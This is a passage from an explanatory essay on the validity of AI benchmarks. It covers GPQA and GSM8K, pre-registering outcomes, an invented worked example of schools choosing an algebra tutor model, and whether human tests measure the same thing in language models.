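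Comparing groups of people is another useful check. Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes to the church by comparing churchgoers' scores with other people's. Experienced mathematics teachers should likewise outscore engineers on the algebra benchmark. If the engineers score as high, the items probably require only algebra.

**Researchers should check scores against an outcome.** For a tutoring benchmark, the outcome is what pupils can do afterwards without the model. Comparing even a few models would show whether a higher benchmark score goes with more learning.

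**A report should state the claim that the score supports.** Broader claims need more evidence, as Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To claim that a model answers such questions well, a developer mainly needs to show that GPQA covers the three subjects well. A claim about scientific questions in general also requires evidence that GPQA scores predict results on other exams, such as those in graduate programmes. A claim about general reasoning requires much more, including evidence that the score does not just reflect memorised facts. Readers can start with three questions from Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, *Validating Claims About AI*: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer test, and what evidence connects the two?

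Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on their review of 445 benchmarks, and these cover many of the same points. The table shows how they apply to GSM8K, the set of school word problems described earlier.

| Recommendation | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Its makers do not measure reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately |
| Measure only the phenomenon | The scorer could accept an expression such as 12 × 8 ÷ 4, so that arithmetic slips cost no marks |
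| Construct a representative dataset | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the items, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The questions were new |
| Prepare for contamination | It needs unpublished questions and a "canary string", a unique piece of text that helps developers find copies in training data |
| Use statistics to compare models | The makers reported several runs with standard deviations |
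| Analyse the errors | The makers did not do this |
| Justify construct validity | The makers compared it with older problem sets but did not explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning |

A checklist cannot show that a benchmark works, because a benchmark could pass all eight checks and still produce scores that predict nothing. But several of the checks take little effort, and an error analysis can reveal that models are failing for reasons unrelated to the construct.

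### Reporting a comparison

Researchers who compare two programmes or models should name the primary outcome before they see any results. If two options are equally good and a team compares them on five unrelated tests, the chance that at least one test shows a difference significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten tests it is 40%. A team that chooses its main test afterwards can report whichever one shows a difference. Companies can do the same with models. Kearns cites a 2025 study in which Singh and colleagues found that selective reporting had distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard.

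If people disagree about which construct matters, naming one test in advance does not help. The study needs at least one measure of each construct, such as a test of skill and a test of understanding. The report should give each result separately, with its margin of error, before any average, so that readers who want an average can choose their own weights.

Two further checks take little time once the data exist. The researchers can leave out each item, or each group of similar items, in turn and see whether the winner changes. They can also report the weight at which the two options tie. Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card", a short form to publish with the results, also includes a question about whether the conclusion would hold under another plausible theory of what the scores measure.

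### An example: choosing an algebra tutor

All the numbers in this example are invented. A group of schools wants an AI model to tutor 13-year-olds in algebra, and has two tests to help it choose between models A and B. The first is a benchmark of 400 algebra problems, scored only on the final answer. The second uses 150 faulty solutions by pupils, 30 for each of five kinds of mistake, and two teachers judge whether the model explains each mistake well.

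Before testing, the schools write down that they want to know whether pupils will get better at solving equations on their own. They make how well a tutor explains errors the primary outcome, because tutors spend much of their time on this. They also require at least 80% of final answers to be correct, because a tutor that often gets the algebra wrong is no use.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Difference (95% margin) |
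|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 92% | 86% | A ahead by 6 points (± 4.3) |
| Explaining errors | 58% | 70% | B ahead by 12 points (± 10.8) |

The margins of error are calculated as if the two models' results were independent. Because both models answered the same items, comparing them item by item would usually give narrower margins.

Averaging the two scores would make this result harder to understand. With equal weights, B leads by 78% to 75%, but A leads by 1.38 to 1.33 if the scores are converted to log-odds first. In percentage points, the two models tie when final answers have two thirds of the weight, so the choice depends on how much the schools care about each skill. They have already decided that, and under their rule B wins because it passes the minimum and explains errors better.

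They then check whether that lead depends on a few items.

| Kind of mistake | A, out of 30 | B, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | 22 | 24 |
| Brackets | 19 | 23 |
| Adding unlike terms | 18 | 22 |
| Dividing only one side | 16 | 20 |
| Fractions | 12 | 16 |

B is ahead on all five kinds of mistake, so no single kind produces the result. B's lead is smallest on wrong signs, which make up 40% of the mistakes in the pupils' real work. The other four kinds make up 15% each. When the schools weight the items by these shares, B's lead falls only from 12 points to 11.

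The teachers notice that B writes longer replies, which may have impressed them. The schools rerun the test with an 80-word limit, and B leads by 66% to 56%. Length therefore probably explains little of the difference, although the margin of error is again about 11 points either way.

None of this shows that pupils learn more from B, so the schools randomly assign 600 pupils to one model or the other for six weeks, then give them all an algebra test without AI. B's pupils finish 0.10 SD ahead, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.26. The estimate favours B, but the trial is too small to establish that pupils learn more from it. The result does make it unlikely that they would learn much less from B than from the other model.

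The schools can say that B explained common mistakes in linear equations better than A, and that pupils who used B learned about as much as those who used A, or somewhat more. They have no evidence about geometry or older pupils, and none that B is better at "mathematical reasoning". If they later give the tutor worked solutions, as the researchers in Turkey did with GPT Tutor, they should repeat the error test, because A may gain more from them than B.

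### The cost of better tests

Marking the error test in this example means reading 300 explanations twice. At three minutes per reading, that takes 30 hours, while a program can mark the final answers in seconds. The trial takes far more work, so a developer who tests a new version every day cannot run one each time. Jo and Wilson acknowledge the view that benchmarks are mainly quick tools for engineers.

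Much of the procedure takes little time, however. A researcher can write a definition in an afternoon and name the primary outcome in a sentence. Wallach and colleagues say that researchers can use their framework without consulting social scientists, though they recommend consulting them when the stakes are high. Salaudeen and colleagues would also require stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, such as for a model that sorts emergency patients rather than one that plays puzzle games. On that view, a developer can use a rough benchmark to choose between two training runs, but the same benchmark should not decide how the law treats a model. That use is already possible, since Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

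### No settled theory of what models can do

A network needs a theory, and there is no agreed theory of language models' abilities. Psychology is a limited guide. Borsboom (2006) wrote that it lacks theories strong enough to motivate the structure of its statistical models. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack writes that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with a network, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Schimmack wants psychologists to start following that advice. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argues instead for moving away from such networks and judging theories by how well they explain.

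Kearns hopes that numbers can make up for some of the weakness of individual benchmarks. With many measures of mathematical reasoning, their separate faults should average out. This works only for faults that the benchmarks do not share. Suppose the construct accounts for 50% of the variation in each benchmark's scores, a shared answer format for 20%, and errors specific to that benchmark for 30%. In an average of n benchmarks,

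share due to the construct = 50 ÷ (50 + 20 + 30/n)

That share is 50% for one benchmark, 68% for ten and 71% for a thousand. To go higher, researchers have to vary the format.

The lack of a theory is a good reason to make narrower claims, but researchers can still measure something useful without one. Cronbach and Meehl thought that even a vague, incomplete network gives a construct some meaning, and they expected early constructs to be little more than summaries of what had been observed. "Explains common mistakes in linear equations" is one such summary. The schools in the example could test a model for this without knowing whether models have a general ability to reason.

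### Do tests for people work for models?

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if its items work the same way in both. For any level of the skill,

probability of a right answer for a person = probability of a right answer for a model

Equal scores mean equal skill only if the test measures the same thing in both groups. Researchers can check this one item at a time. For example, among people and models who all got about 60% of the other items right, if 70% of the people but only 30% of the models answer an item correctly, that item probably depends on something else that differs between the groups. Like the item-level checks on teaching programmes, this check misses anything that affects every item equally, such as models having read the whole test.

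There are good reasons to expect tests designed for people to fail as measures of language models. Freiesleben notes that the models' training data may include many psychological test items, so a test meant to measure reasoning can end up measuring memory. Jo and Wilson add that theories of human testing treat most mistakes as random, while a model's mistakes can depend systematically on the phrasing of the question, the preceding conversation or the operator's settings. Response times also need a different interpretation, because a slow answer may be a sign of effort in a person but the result of a busy server in a model.

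Exams for people can also be short because people who have one skill tend to have related ones. A medical exam does not have to check whether a candidate can hold a conversation. The Oxford trial of medical advice suggests that nobody should assume a model can do so because it passes the exam.

Wallach and colleagues warn against simply giving models tests designed for people, but they want AI researchers to borrow social scientists' methods for checking tests. Freiesleben would still start from human theories, because readers will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a benchmark's makers intend. That is a reason to check that the test measures the same thing in models as in people (measurement invariance) before using the word, and to choose a plainer label if the check fails.

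A buyer choosing between two models needs only items that work the same way for both models, whether or not they work that way for people. The items would not work the same way if just one developer had trained its model on the test's questions or format. The buyer can guard against this by writing new items, as the schools in the example could do with the next term's homework.
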